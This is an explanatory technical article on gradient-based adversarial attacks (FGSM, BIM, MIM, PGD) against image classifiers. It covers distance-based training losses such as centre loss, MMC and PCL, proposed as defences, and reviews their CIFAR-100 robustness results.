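# Why multi-step gradient attacks defeat defences that separate classes in feature space

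## What do FGSM, BIM, MIM and PGD do, and how is robustness measured?

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a neural network misclassifies it. One family of defences trains the network to gather its internal representations of each class into a tight cluster and push the clusters apart, in the hope that a small change to an image will not move it from one cluster to another. Researchers test these defences by attacking the trained network. Four standard attacks are the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), the Momentum Iterative Method (MIM) and Projected Gradient Descent (PGD). All four alter the image by following the gradient of the network's loss, FGSM in a single step and the other three in many.

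### From pixels to a class

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Its inner layers turn that list into a feature, the vector $f$ that the network computes just before classification. The last layer holds a weight vector $w_j$ and an offset $b_j$ for each class $j$, and computes from them a raw score for the class, the logit:

$$z_j = w_j^\top f + b_j$$

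The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, $p_j = e^{z_j} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. The class with the highest logit is the network's answer. The network in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2019) has this layout. Its defence, the Prototype Conformity Loss, acts on $f$ and on the outputs of some earlier layers.

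Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy $L(x,y) = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the true class $y$ of image $x$. The loss is zero when $p_y = 1$ and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero.

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 classes, with 10,000 of them reserved for testing, which leaves 5,000 training images per class (Saito and Roy, 2018, *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*). CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size but 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training images.

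### What the attacker knows and may change

A claim of robustness means little unless it specifies the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask for a threat model that defines the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities.

Robustness evaluations usually make the harshest assumption about the attacker's knowledge, which is that the attacker is white-box. A white-box attacker knows the network, its weights and its training loss, and can compute gradients through it. Carlini and colleagues defend this assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that designers should assume the enemy knows how the system works because they cannot count on keeping it secret. A network that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands one who knows less, but a network that withstands a less informed attacker may still fail against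 a white-box one.

The attacker's capability is a perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, which is the most the attacker may change any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacked image $x'$ must satisfy $\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where the norm is the largest single change. A common choice is 8/255, or about 0.031. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and the attacker may change all of them at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues use 8/255 for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust models. They rely on budgets that the literature has accepted as too small to change an image's true class. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives, as a model of a complete claim, 90% accuracy against an attacker who has full white-box access and a per-pixel limit of 0.031.

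Real attackers do not have to stay within a per-pixel limit, and Carlini and colleagues call this threat model highly limited. They still use it because it is precise, and because a network that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

With the weights fixed, the attacker's problem is then to choose the change $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta,\, y)$$

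*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats FGSM and its multi-step variants as attempts to solve this problem. The attacker computes gradients by backpropagation, as in training, but with respect to the pixels instead of the weights.

The attacker wants a wrong answer, and the loss is only a proxy for that. With $k$ classes, a cross-entropy above $\log k$ guarantees a wrong answer, because the true class's probability $p_y$ is then below $1/k$ and some other class must have a higher probability. If the cross-entropy is below $\log 2$, $p_y$ is above $1/2$ and the answer is right. Between these two values, whether the answer is right depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes.

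### One step: FGSM

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, obtained FGSM by treating the loss as if it were a linear function of the pixels. Write $g = \nabla_x L(x,y)$ for the gradient at the clean image. Near $x$ the loss is roughly $L(x,y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$, so each pixel value makes its own separate contribution $g_i \delta_i$. Under the budget, the most it can contribute is $\epsilon |g_i|$, and it does so when it moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of $g_i$. Doing this for all pixel values at once gives

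$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y))$$

The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. The sign function keeps only this direction, so a pixel with a tiny influence on the loss moves as far as one with a large influence. The formula has a plus sign because the attacker wants to increase the loss, which training tries to reduce.

The linear approximation also explains why such small changes do damage. The predicted rise in the loss is $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, a sum of 3,072 terms for a CIFAR image. Each term is small, but none is negative, so they add up. For logistic regression, a model with a single layer of weights, FGSM gives the exact worst perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. At a budget of 0.25, the attack raised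 its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

Deep networks are not linear, so FGSM is only as good as the linear approximation of the loss over the whole distance $\epsilon$. Its main advantage is that it needs only one gradient computation per image. Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow, write that FGSM was proposed to demonstrate the linearity of neural networks and was "never intended to be a strong attack" for evaluating them.

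### Many steps: BIM, PGD and MIM

BIM repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size $\alpha$. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, start from the clean image, $x_0 = x$, and apply

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{\, x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y)) \,\}$$

Each step computes a new gradient at the current image $x_t$, so the attacker can adjust direction as the loss surface curves. Clipping acts on each pixel value separately. If a value differs from its clean-image value by more than $\epsilon$, clipping reduces the difference to $\epsilon$. It also keeps every value within the legal brightness range. The clip must stay centred on the clean image at every step. Mustafa and colleagues print a PGD formula that centres it on the current image instead, which would not limit the total change and looks like a misprint.

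PGD, in the form in which Mądry and colleagues used it, adds a random start. *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library of attacks, writes out the whole procedure:

$$x_0 = x + u, \quad u \sim \mathcal{U}(-\epsilon, \epsilon)$$

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\{\, x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y)) \,\}$$

Here $u$ is noise drawn separately for each pixel value, uniformly from the allowed range. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. For a per-pixel limit, this is the same as BIM's clipping. The name PGD includes "descent" because optimisation problems are conventionally written as minimisation, and maximising the loss is the same as minimising its negative.

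BIM always starts from the same point, so it always ends at the same point for a given image and settings. With a random start, the attacker can run PGD again from a different point (a restart) and keep whichever result fools the network. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but the final losses for any one image were close together. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD does, though they granted that isolated higher maxima might exist. They had trained their networks with cross-entropy, some on clean images and some on attacked ones, so the experiment does not show whether the maxima would have similarly close losses in a class-separating network.

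MIM changes the direction of the step. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, keep a running sum $g_t$ of past gradients, starting from $g_0 = 0$ and $x_0 = x$, and step along the sign of the sum:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\|_1}$$

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. Dividing by it puts the gradients from all steps on the same scale, since their raw size varies considerably between steps. A gradient from $k$ steps back has weight $\mu^k$, where $\mu$ is the decay factor. At $\mu = 0$, past gradients have no weight and MIM becomes BIM. Dong and colleagues used $\mu = 1$, which gives all past gradients full weight. MIM accumulates gradients to steady the direction of the search, so that one unusual gradient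 does not send it into a poor local maximum.

Momentum helps mostly when the attacker has no access to the target. Dong and colleagues attacked 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, at a budget of 16/255. Against Inception v3, the network whose gradients they used, BIM and MIM both succeeded every time and FGSM succeeded in 72.3% of cases. When they tested the same altered images on a different network, Inception v4, MIM's images fooled it in 48.8% of cases, compared with 22.8% for BIM's. BIM and MIM should therefore give similar figures in the white-box setting. Carlini and colleagues call BIM nearly identical to PGD apart from PGD's random first step, and would prefer to see one of them combined with a different kind of attack than both used together. Poor results for a defence under BIM, MIM and PGD therefore largely repeat the same finding.

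The strength of a multi-step attack depends as much on its step size and number of steps as on which method is used, and these settings differ between papers.

| Settings used by | Attack | Budget (in 1/255) | Step size (in 1/255) | Steps | Steps × step size ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, at a budget of 8 | BIM | 8 | 1 | 10 | 1.25 |
| Dong and colleagues | MIM | 16 | 1.6 | 10 | 1 |
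| Mądry and colleagues, hardest CIFAR-10 test | PGD | 8 | 2 | 20 | 5 |
| Mustafa and colleagues, CIFAR | BIM, MIM, PGD | 7.65 | 0.765 | 10 | 1 |

The last column gives the distance that a pixel value could travel if its gradient never changed sign, in multiples of the budget. At a ratio of 1, a BIM or MIM attack that starts from the clean image can move a pixel value to the edge of the budget only if every step goes in the same direction. With PGD, the random start may put the pixel value at the opposite edge, and then even steps that all go in the same direction only bring it back to its clean value. Ten steps of a tenth of the budget give this ratio, so they are a legitimate but mild test. The 20 steps used by Mądry and colleagues are enough to cross the whole allowed range two and a half times.

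### Targeted and untargeted attacks

The formulas so far are untargeted: any wrong class will do. In a targeted attack the attacker picks a class $t$ in advance and tries to make the network answer $t$. Two things change in the formula. The label becomes $t$, and the plus becomes a minus, because the attacker now wants the loss for that label to fall. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, gives the targeted FGSM as

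$$x' = x - \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, t))$$

and the same two changes convert BIM, MIM and PGD. Kurakin and colleagues introduced a targeted BIM because untargeted attacks on ImageNet often produced dull mistakes, one breed of sled dog for another. Their version aims at whichever class the network considers least likely for the clean image.

Saito and Roy measure targeted attacks by success rate, the share of images that the network assigns to the attacker's chosen class, and untargeted attacks by accuracy, the share that the network still classifies correctly. A defender wants a low success rate and high accuracy. A targeted success rate of 30% does not mean that the network classified the other 70% correctly, since it may have assigned many of those images to a third class.

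### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robustness evaluations aim to measure robust accuracy, which Croce and colleagues define as the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Images that the network misclassifies without any attack count as failures, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size. The allowed set around a single image is a box in 3,072 dimensions, and Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Researchers therefore run an attack and report the network's accuracy on the attacked images.

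Suppose a network still classifies 40 of 100 test images correctly after a PGD attack. For each of the other 60, there is an image within the budget that the network gets wrong. For the 40, PGD found no such image. There may be none, or PGD may have taken too few steps or followed gradients that didn't lead to one. The true robust accuracy is therefore at most 40%, and it could be zero. Any accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound in this sense, and a stronger attack can only lower it.

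Attacking one fixed network in several ways shows how loose the bound can be. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD-attacked images had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images. At the same attack budget, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps. Other attacks can lower the bound further. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), a different attack brought it more than 22 percentage points below PGD's for one adversarially trained MNIST network. Mądry and colleagues also cite earlier work that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, measured with FGSM alone. That figure must overestimate robustness, because an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey, which no classifier could recognise.

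Unlike attacks, which give an upper bound on robust accuracy, certified methods give a lower bound by proving that no perturbation within the budget changes the network's answer for a given image. Croce and colleagues exclude these bounds from their leaderboard because they are often far below the true value, especially when the network was not trained for certification.

The less demanding remedy is to run several attacks and count an image as safe only if the model still classifies it correctly under all of them. AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, does this. The rule has to apply to each image separately because two attacks that each leave 40% accuracy may fool different images. The combined upper bound on robust accuracy is then below 40%, whereas averaging the two results would still give 40%.

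### The puzzle

Networks trained with class-separating losses hold up well against FGSM. They do much worse against BIM, MIM and PGD with the same perturbation budget and the same knowledge of the network, and some lose nearly all of their accuracy. Some gap is normal because an attack with many steps should beat one with a single step, and Carlini and colleagues tell evaluators to check for this. But the size of the gap needs explaining. If the clusters were too far apart for any small change to bridge, the number of steps should make little difference.

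## How do distance-based losses separate the classes, and why were they expected to resist attack?

The training loss produces the tight, widely separated clusters. Ordinary cross-entropy also separates the classes, but it barely constrains their shape and spacing in feature space. A distance-based loss contains a term that depends on how far a feature lies from a class centre, the point around which the loss gathers that class. Researchers have proposed or tested five such losses as defences against adversarial images.

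### What cross-entropy leaves open

Cross-entropy has an equivalent form that contains only the differences between logits:

$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{z_j - z_y}\Big)$$

Raising all the logits by the same amount does not change the loss. The loss is small whenever the true class's logit is much larger than the others, wherever the feature lies.

Each logit is a linear function of the feature $f$, so with two classes, the features with a given loss lie on a flat surface, and those with a lower loss fill all of the space on one side of it. Two images of the same class can therefore have features that are far apart. Mustafa and colleagues point out that cross-entropy also doesn't enforce an explicit margin between the regions of different classes.

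The loss never reaches zero either. It keeps falling as a feature moves farther beyond the surface, so training tends to drive features outwards rather than closer together. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) analysed this tendency in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* and concluded that features with a low loss spread sparsely over the space. In practice, batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs during training, stops features from moving outwards indefinitely.

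A two-dimensional feature space with three classes makes the alternatives easier to compare. The first class has its centre at (0, 0), and the other two have theirs at (4, 0) and (−4, 0). An image of the first class has the feature (0, 3), which is 3 units from its own centre and 5 from each of the others. The first centre is 4 units from each of the other two.

### Centre loss

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition*, proposed the centre loss to improve face recognition. Earlier losses in that field compared images in pairs or triples, and the number of possible pairs and triples explodes on a large dataset. The centre loss needs one comparison per image, between its feature and the centre $c_y$ of its class. Training adds it to cross-entropy with a weight $\lambda$:

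$$L = L_{CE} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|f - c_y\|^2$$

In the example the squared distance is 9, so the centre loss is 4.5 before weighting. Its gradient with respect to the feature is $f - c_y$, so training pulls each feature straight towards its centre, and pulls harder the farther away the feature is.

The network learns the centres during training. After each batch of images, a centre moves part of the way towards the features of its class in that batch, so it roughly follows their average.

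The only centre in the formula is $c_y$, so the centre loss would still be 4.5 if the other two centres in the example moved in to (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Only the cross-entropy term keeps the classes apart. Without it, the loss has a useless solution in which every feature and every centre is at the same point. Pang and colleagues therefore describe training with the centre loss as a constant trade-off between spreading the classes apart and tightening each one.

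Agarwal, Nguyen and Schonfeld (2018) adopted this combination as a defence, with $\lambda = 1$, in *Improving Robustness to Adversarial Examples by Encouraging Discriminative Features*.

### L-GM: softmax over distances

The two terms of Wen's combination measure different things. Cross-entropy scores a feature by its inner product with a weight vector, while the centre loss measures a straight-line distance to a separate point. Wan, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Feature Distribution for Loss Functions in Image Classification*, objected to this mismatch and built both terms from one distance. Their large-margin Gaussian Mixture loss, L-GM, treats the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud with a learned centre $c_j$ and a learned variance along each feature dimension. Put the variances of class $j$ on the diagonal of a matrix $\Lambda_j$. The distance to the class is then

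$$D_j = \tfrac{1}{2}(f - c_j)^\top \Lambda_j^{-1} (f - c_j)$$

so a given displacement counts for less along a dimension in which the cloud is wide. If every variance is 1, $D_j$ is simply half the squared distance. With that simplification, the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{-(1+\alpha) D_y}}{e^{-(1+\alpha) D_y} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-D_j}} + \lambda D_y$$

The first term is a softmax over negative distances. During training, $\alpha$ creates a margin by inflating the distance to the true class, so a feature has to be closer to its own centre than to any other by a factor of $1 + \alpha$, measured in $D$. Wan and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ for MNIST, 0.3 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for CIFAR-100 because they expected a large margin to make optimisation harder with many classes.

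The loss includes the second term because the first does little to tighten a cluster. In the example, $D_y$ is 4.5 and the other two distances are 12.5. Without a margin, the softmax gives the true class a probability of 99.93%, and the first term is only 0.0007. That leaves almost nothing to correct, even though the feature's distance from its centre is three quarters of the distance between that centre and the nearest other one. Wan and colleagues make the point more generally: the network can classify a feature correctly even when it is far from its centre, provided the other centres are farther away.

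The second term, likelihood regularisation, continues to pull features towards their class centre. At the paper's setting of $\lambda = 0.1$, it contributes 0.45 in the example, several hundred times as much as the first term. With unit variances and equally common classes, it is identical to the centre loss, apart from a constant.

### MMLDA and MMC: centres chosen in advance

Learned centres can end up anywhere that training takes them. Pang, Du and Zhu (2018), in *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, fixed the centres before training instead and left the network to learn only the mapping from images to features. Their loss, MMLDA, is again a softmax over distances:

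$$L_{MMLDA} = -\log \frac{e^{-\frac{1}{2}\|f - c_y^*\|^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\frac{1}{2}\|f - c_j^*\|^2}}$$

The star marks a fixed centre. All the centres lie at distance $r$ from the origin, in directions that make the smallest angle between any two as large as possible. Every pair then has the same angle between them, with a cosine of $-1/(k-1)$ for $k$ classes. Two centres lie on opposite sides of the origin, three form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. The arrangement needs a feature space of at least $k - 1$ dimensions.

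A procedure constructs the centres one at a time. The first is a unit vector along the first axis. For each later centre, the procedure sets one coordinate at a time so that the inner product with each earlier centre equals $-1/(k-1)$, then sets the next coordinate to make the length 1. Finally, it multiplies all the centres by $r$. For three classes and $r = 10$, the centres are (10, 0), (−5, 8.66) and (−5, −8.66).

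The distance between any two centres is $r\sqrt{2k/(k-1)}$. At $r = 10$ it is 14.9 for ten classes and 14.2 for a hundred, so having ten times as many classes reduces the separation only slightly. The angle between any two centres shrinks from about 96 degrees to just over 90, so a hundred centres are all almost at right angles to one another, which is possible in a high-dimensional space.

Pang, Du and Zhu justified the arrangement with a theorem. Suppose that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with unit variance around its centre, that two classes are equally common, and that their centres are a distance $\Delta$ apart. The boundary between the classes runs halfway between the centres. A feature's signed distance to that boundary then has a mean of $\Delta/2$ and a variance of 1, and the expected absolute distance is

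$$\mathbb{E}[\text{distance}] = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\, e^{-\Delta^2/8} + \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\Big[1 - 2\Phi\big(-\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\big)\Big]$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expression grows with $\Delta$ and is practically equal to $\Delta/2$ once $\Delta$ exceeds 10. They took the smallest of these expected distances, over all pairs of classes, as the measure of a classifier's robustness. A second theorem proves that the equal-angle arrangement maximises it, in the $\Delta/2$ approximation, for a given $r$.

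Training with MMLDA does not make the theorem's premise true, though. Because all the centres have the same length, the squared lengths cancel in the softmax and the loss becomes

$$L_{MMLDA} = -\log \frac{e^{f^\top c_y^*}}{\sum_j e^{f^\top c_j^*}}$$

This is ordinary softmax cross-entropy with fixed weight vectors and no offsets. With the three centres above, a feature at (1, 0) is a tenth of the way from the origin to its own centre at (10, 0). Its inner products with the three centres are 10, −5 and −5, so its loss is already below one millionth. Training therefore barely moves it any farther, although it is only 0.87 units from the nearest boundary, compared with 8.66 units for a feature at the centre.

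In the 2019 paper, Pang and colleagues drew the consequence and removed the softmax from training. Their Max-Mahalanobis center loss, MMC, keeps the fixed centres and uses only the squared distance to the right one:

$$L_{MMC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|f - c_y^*\|^2$$

The feature at (1, 0) now has a loss of 40.5, and only a feature exactly at its class centre has a loss of zero. MMC uses the same formula as the centre loss, but it does not need cross-entropy because its fixed centres prevent the features from all collapsing to one point. After training, a softmax can still turn the distances into class probabilities.

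The radius $r$ is the only number left to choose. According to the MMLDA paper, the classes overlap if $r$ is too small, but if it is too large, the network's weights tend to grow sharply during training and the network overfits. Pang and colleagues chose $r = 10$ by cross-validation on CIFAR-10, and the later paper kept that value for MMC.

Equal spacing also doesn't reflect how similar the classes are. In a two-dimensional map of CIFAR-10 test features from an MMLDA network, cats and dogs lay close together, even though their assigned centres are as far apart as any other pair. For CIFAR-100, whose classes fall into 20 groups of five, the MMC paper proposes widely spaced centres for the groups and five closer ones within each group, but leaves the experiment to future work.

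### PCL: pulling and pushing at several depths

The Prototype Conformity Loss of Mustafa and colleagues, PCL, returns to learned centres and adds explicit terms that push the classes apart:

$$L_{PC} = \|f - c_y\| - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq y}\Big(\|f - c_j\| + \|c_y - c_j\|\Big)$$

The first term pulls the feature towards its own centre. The terms in the sum have a minus sign in front of them, so training increases them: it pushes the feature away from the other centres and the centres away from one another. The distances are not squared. In the example,

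$$L_{PC} = 3 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(5+4) + (5+4)\big] = -6$$

A negative loss is harmless, since training depends only on whether the loss rises or falls. Moving the feature onto its own centre would lower the loss to −8, the lowest possible value with these three centres. Unlike the centre loss, PCL also depends on the other classes' centres. If those moved in to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), PCL would rise from −6 to about −1.2.

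Training can also lower PCL by enlarging the whole arrangement. Doubling every coordinate in the example gives −12, and the formula sets no limit on further scaling. A wide gap between PCL clusters may therefore reflect only a larger scale. MMC prevents this by fixing the radius.

The extended version of the paper, *Deeply Supervised Discriminative Learning for Adversarial Defense* by Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, squares every distance in the formula, which changes the value in the example to 9 − 41 = −32. The gradient with respect to the feature $f$ then becomes twice the difference between the average of the other centres and $c_y$, so it no longer depends on $f$. Training would push all the features of a class in the same direction with the same force, wherever they lay, which cannot gather them into a cluster. In the example, the average of the other centres coincides with $c_y$, so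 the gradient is zero and the loss is −32 everywhere. Both versions report essentially the same table of robustness results for PCL, so at most one of the formulas can describe the networks that produced it. The unsquared formula fits the method as both papers describe it.

Mustafa and colleagues use PCL alongside cross-entropy and apply it at more than one depth, a technique called deep supervision. Their network for CIFAR images, ResNet-110, has 110 layers grouped into a few large blocks. PCL acts on the last feature, a vector of 1,024 numbers, and on the outputs of the last two blocks. Those outputs are stacks of small feature maps, so an auxiliary branch, a side path leading to the loss, first averages each map into a single number. For the earlier block, the branch then passes these averages through an extra layer that produces 512 numbers. Each depth has its own set of class centres.

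Their total loss is one cross-entropy term plus a PCL term for each depth. The branches give the earlier layers a training signal that does not have to travel back through all the later layers, where it can fade. They trained the CIFAR networks for 200 passes through the data with cross-entropy alone, then for 300 with the combined loss.

The depth at which PCL is applied affects accuracy. On CIFAR-10, applying it only after the first layer cut accuracy on clean images from 90.8% to 74.3%, whereas applying it only to the last feature gave 91.1%. Mustafa and colleagues found that networks with PCL in the early layers could not separate the deep features by class. Applying it at the three deepest positions together gave the highest accuracy under attack of the combinations they tested.

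The five losses differ most in where a single feature would come to rest if the centres stayed still:

| Loss | Centres | Softmax in training | What keeps the classes apart | Where one feature's loss is lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre loss with cross-entropy | Learned | In the cross-entropy term | Cross-entropy | Near its centre, displaced by cross-entropy |
| L-GM | Learned, with variances | Over distances | Softmax with a margin | Near its centre, displaced by the softmax term |
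| MMLDA | Fixed | Over distances | Fixed positions and softmax | Nowhere in particular: it keeps falling outwards |
| MMC | Fixed | None | Fixed positions | At its centre |
| PCL with cross-entropy | Learned | In the cross-entropy term | Explicit push terms and cross-entropy | At its centre for the PCL term, displaced by cross-entropy |

### Why separation seemed to promise robustness

Earlier theoretical work had found that learning a robust classifier can take far more training examples than learning an accurate one, and had suggested that datasets such as CIFAR-10 may be too small. Pang and colleagues argued that a loss could help by packing the features of each class densely, even though the images themselves are fixed in pixel space. Each feature would then have enough neighbours for the network to learn reliable behaviour around it.

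They define sample density as the number of training features in a small region divided by the region's volume. Under MMC, all the features of a class with loss $C$ lie on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{2C}$ around the centre. For a feature space of $d$ dimensions, they derive

$$\text{density} \propto \frac{N_y\, p_y(C)}{C^{(d-1)/2}}$$

where $N_y$ is the number of training images in the class and $p_y(C)$ describes how common the loss value $C$ is among them. In plain words, as training lowers the loss, the same features crowd into a rapidly shrinking volume. In ten dimensions, halving the radius of a thin shell of fixed thickness leaves 1/512 of its volume. (The exponent should strictly be $(d-2)/2$, because the derivation multiplies the sphere's surface by a step in the loss instead of a step in the radius. The conclusion is the same.)

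A second reason softmax losses do worse by this measure is that they depend mainly on the gap between the true class and its closest competitor, so the numerator includes only images that share both. On CIFAR-100, that is about 5 training images for each combination of true class and competitor, compared with all 500 images of a class for MMC.

The density result is geometrically sound, but Pang and colleagues offer its link to robustness only as an intuition. The theory they start from concerns the number of training examples, and packing features more tightly does not add examples.

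Mustafa and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the closeness of different classes in feature space, so they train the network to learn "distinct and distant decision regions for each class". For each image, they consider the set of features an attacker can reach within the budget. If the sets for images of different classes don't overlap, they argue, the attacker has no usable perturbation. Their two propositions formalising this argument take the size of the sets as given. In their view, visually dissimilar images should also map to different regions at every depth, so they apply PCL to inner layers. The extended paper claims more broadly that distance-based objectives suit robust learning better than cross-entropy does.

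Wan and colleagues hoped only to detect attacked images. A network trained with L-GM gives a likelihood for each feature as well as a class, and it can reject the image when the likelihood is too low. In their MNIST experiments, the features of several FGSM images fell far outside every cloud. A later paper on the same loss, *Shaping Deep Feature Space towards Gaussian Mixture for Visual Classification* (2020), argues that the symmetric feature space the loss produces makes the classifier itself more robust.

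Agarwal and colleagues argue that loose clusters leave low-probability "pockets" between the classes, regions with few training features where an attacker can place an altered image. Compact clusters with wide gaps should leave fewer pockets. The paper connects this to local robustness, which requires a network to assign the same class to every image within a distance $\delta$ of a given image. It interprets $\delta$ as the distance needed to push a point from one cluster into another. However, $\delta$ measures distance between images, while the paper's plots show clusters of features.

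One of their own observations fits poorly with the argument. They trained small MNIST networks with and without the centre loss, then trained both kinds again with FGSM images included. The added images brought the classes closer together in feature space, yet both kinds of network became more accurate under FGSM, though FGSM is a weak test.

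## What happened to these losses on CIFAR-100?

CIFAR-100 is a hard test for a defence that relies on clusters, because the features must form 100 clusters from only 500 training images each. Three groups published results on it between 2018 and 2020: Agarwal and colleagues for the centre loss, Mustafa and colleagues for PCL, and Pang and colleagues for MMC and three older distance-based losses. The figures below are the results as they stood in 2020, because other researchers later re-tested PCL and MMC with stronger attacks.

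The test set has 10,000 images, so one percentage point is 100 images. In the second and third studies, the cross-entropy networks classify about 72% of clean images correctly, so more than a quarter of the test set counts as a failure before any attack begins.

### Centre loss

Agarwal and colleagues added the centre loss to cross-entropy and trained five models per architecture, so they could report spreads and p-values as well as averages. The architectures included ResNet-18, whose shortcut connections carry a block's input past the block, and DenseNet-40, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block.

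| Network | Cross-entropy alone, PGD (%) | With centre loss, FGSM (%) | With centre loss, PGD (%) | PGD accuracy as a share of FGSM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.32 | 43.43 | 5.16 | 12% |
| DenseNet-40 | 0.07 | 32.08 | 1.89 | 6% |

The centre loss helps under PGD. It raises the number of correct answers out of 10,000 from 32 to 516 on ResNet-18 and from 7 to 189 on DenseNet-40, where random guessing would get about 100. But a p-value for such a comparison only measures the evidence that the two losses differ, which can be strong even when both networks are useless under attack.

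The paper gives a budget of 0.3 for MNIST, but no budget, number of steps or step size for CIFAR. The CIFAR budget may not be the same, since 0.3 is about ten times the usual 0.03 for colour photographs. Without the budget, nobody can tell whether 43.43% under FGSM is a strong result or the product of a very small perturbation. The fall from 43.43% to 5.16% is easier to interpret if both attacks had the same budget, as is usual.

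### PCL

Mustafa and colleagues state a perturbation budget of 0.03. They attacked two versions of ResNet-110, one trained with cross-entropy alone and one with PCL added at three depths. They ran BIM, MIM and PGD for 10 steps each.

| Attack | Cross-entropy (%) | PCL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.65 | 71.90 |
| FGSM | 20.0 | 56.9 |
| BIM | 4.2 | 28.0 |
| MIM | 3.52 | 28.7 |
| PGD | 0.17 | 25.9 |
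| C&W | 1.1 | 31.1 |

The attack in the last row, Carlini and Wagner's (C&W), has no fixed per-pixel limit, so it does not share the budget of the other rows. It minimises the Euclidean size of the change plus a constant times a term that falls as a wrong class's logit overtakes the true class's. Mustafa and colleagues ran it for 1,000 steps with the constant at 0.1.

PCL lowers clean accuracy by less than one point and nearly triples accuracy under FGSM. The model keeps about 46% of that FGSM accuracy under PGD, a far larger share than with the centre loss in the first study. Accuracy still falls by 31 points when the attacker takes ten steps instead of one.

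At a smaller budget of 0.005, about 1.3 of the 255 brightness steps, PGD cuts the PCL network's accuracy from 71.9% to 42.2%. FGSM cuts it only to 56.9% with a budget of 0.03, six times as large. Any change that fits within 0.005 also fits within 0.03, so for at least 14.7% of the test images, FGSM missed an adversarial example that lay within a sixth of its budget. High accuracy under FGSM is therefore weak evidence that the nearest adversarial example is far away.

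The rest of the curve is much flatter. Accuracy under PGD is 38.9% at a budget of 0.01 and 25.9% at 0.03. It drops 29.7 points over the first 0.005 of budget and 16.3 over the next 0.025. The cross-entropy network falls to 26.6%, 11.7% and 0.17% at budgets of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.03. PCL clearly has some effect, but about two fifths of the images it classifies correctly lie within little more than one brightness step of a wrong answer, however widely the training has spaced the clusters.

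Mustafa and colleagues also list a rival defence, Adaptive Diversity Promoting, which trains an ensemble of networks to differ in their predictions and kept 18.3% accuracy under PGD at a perturbation size of 0.01. They knew of no other published defence with CIFAR-100 results, so PCL's lead on this dataset was over only one earlier method.

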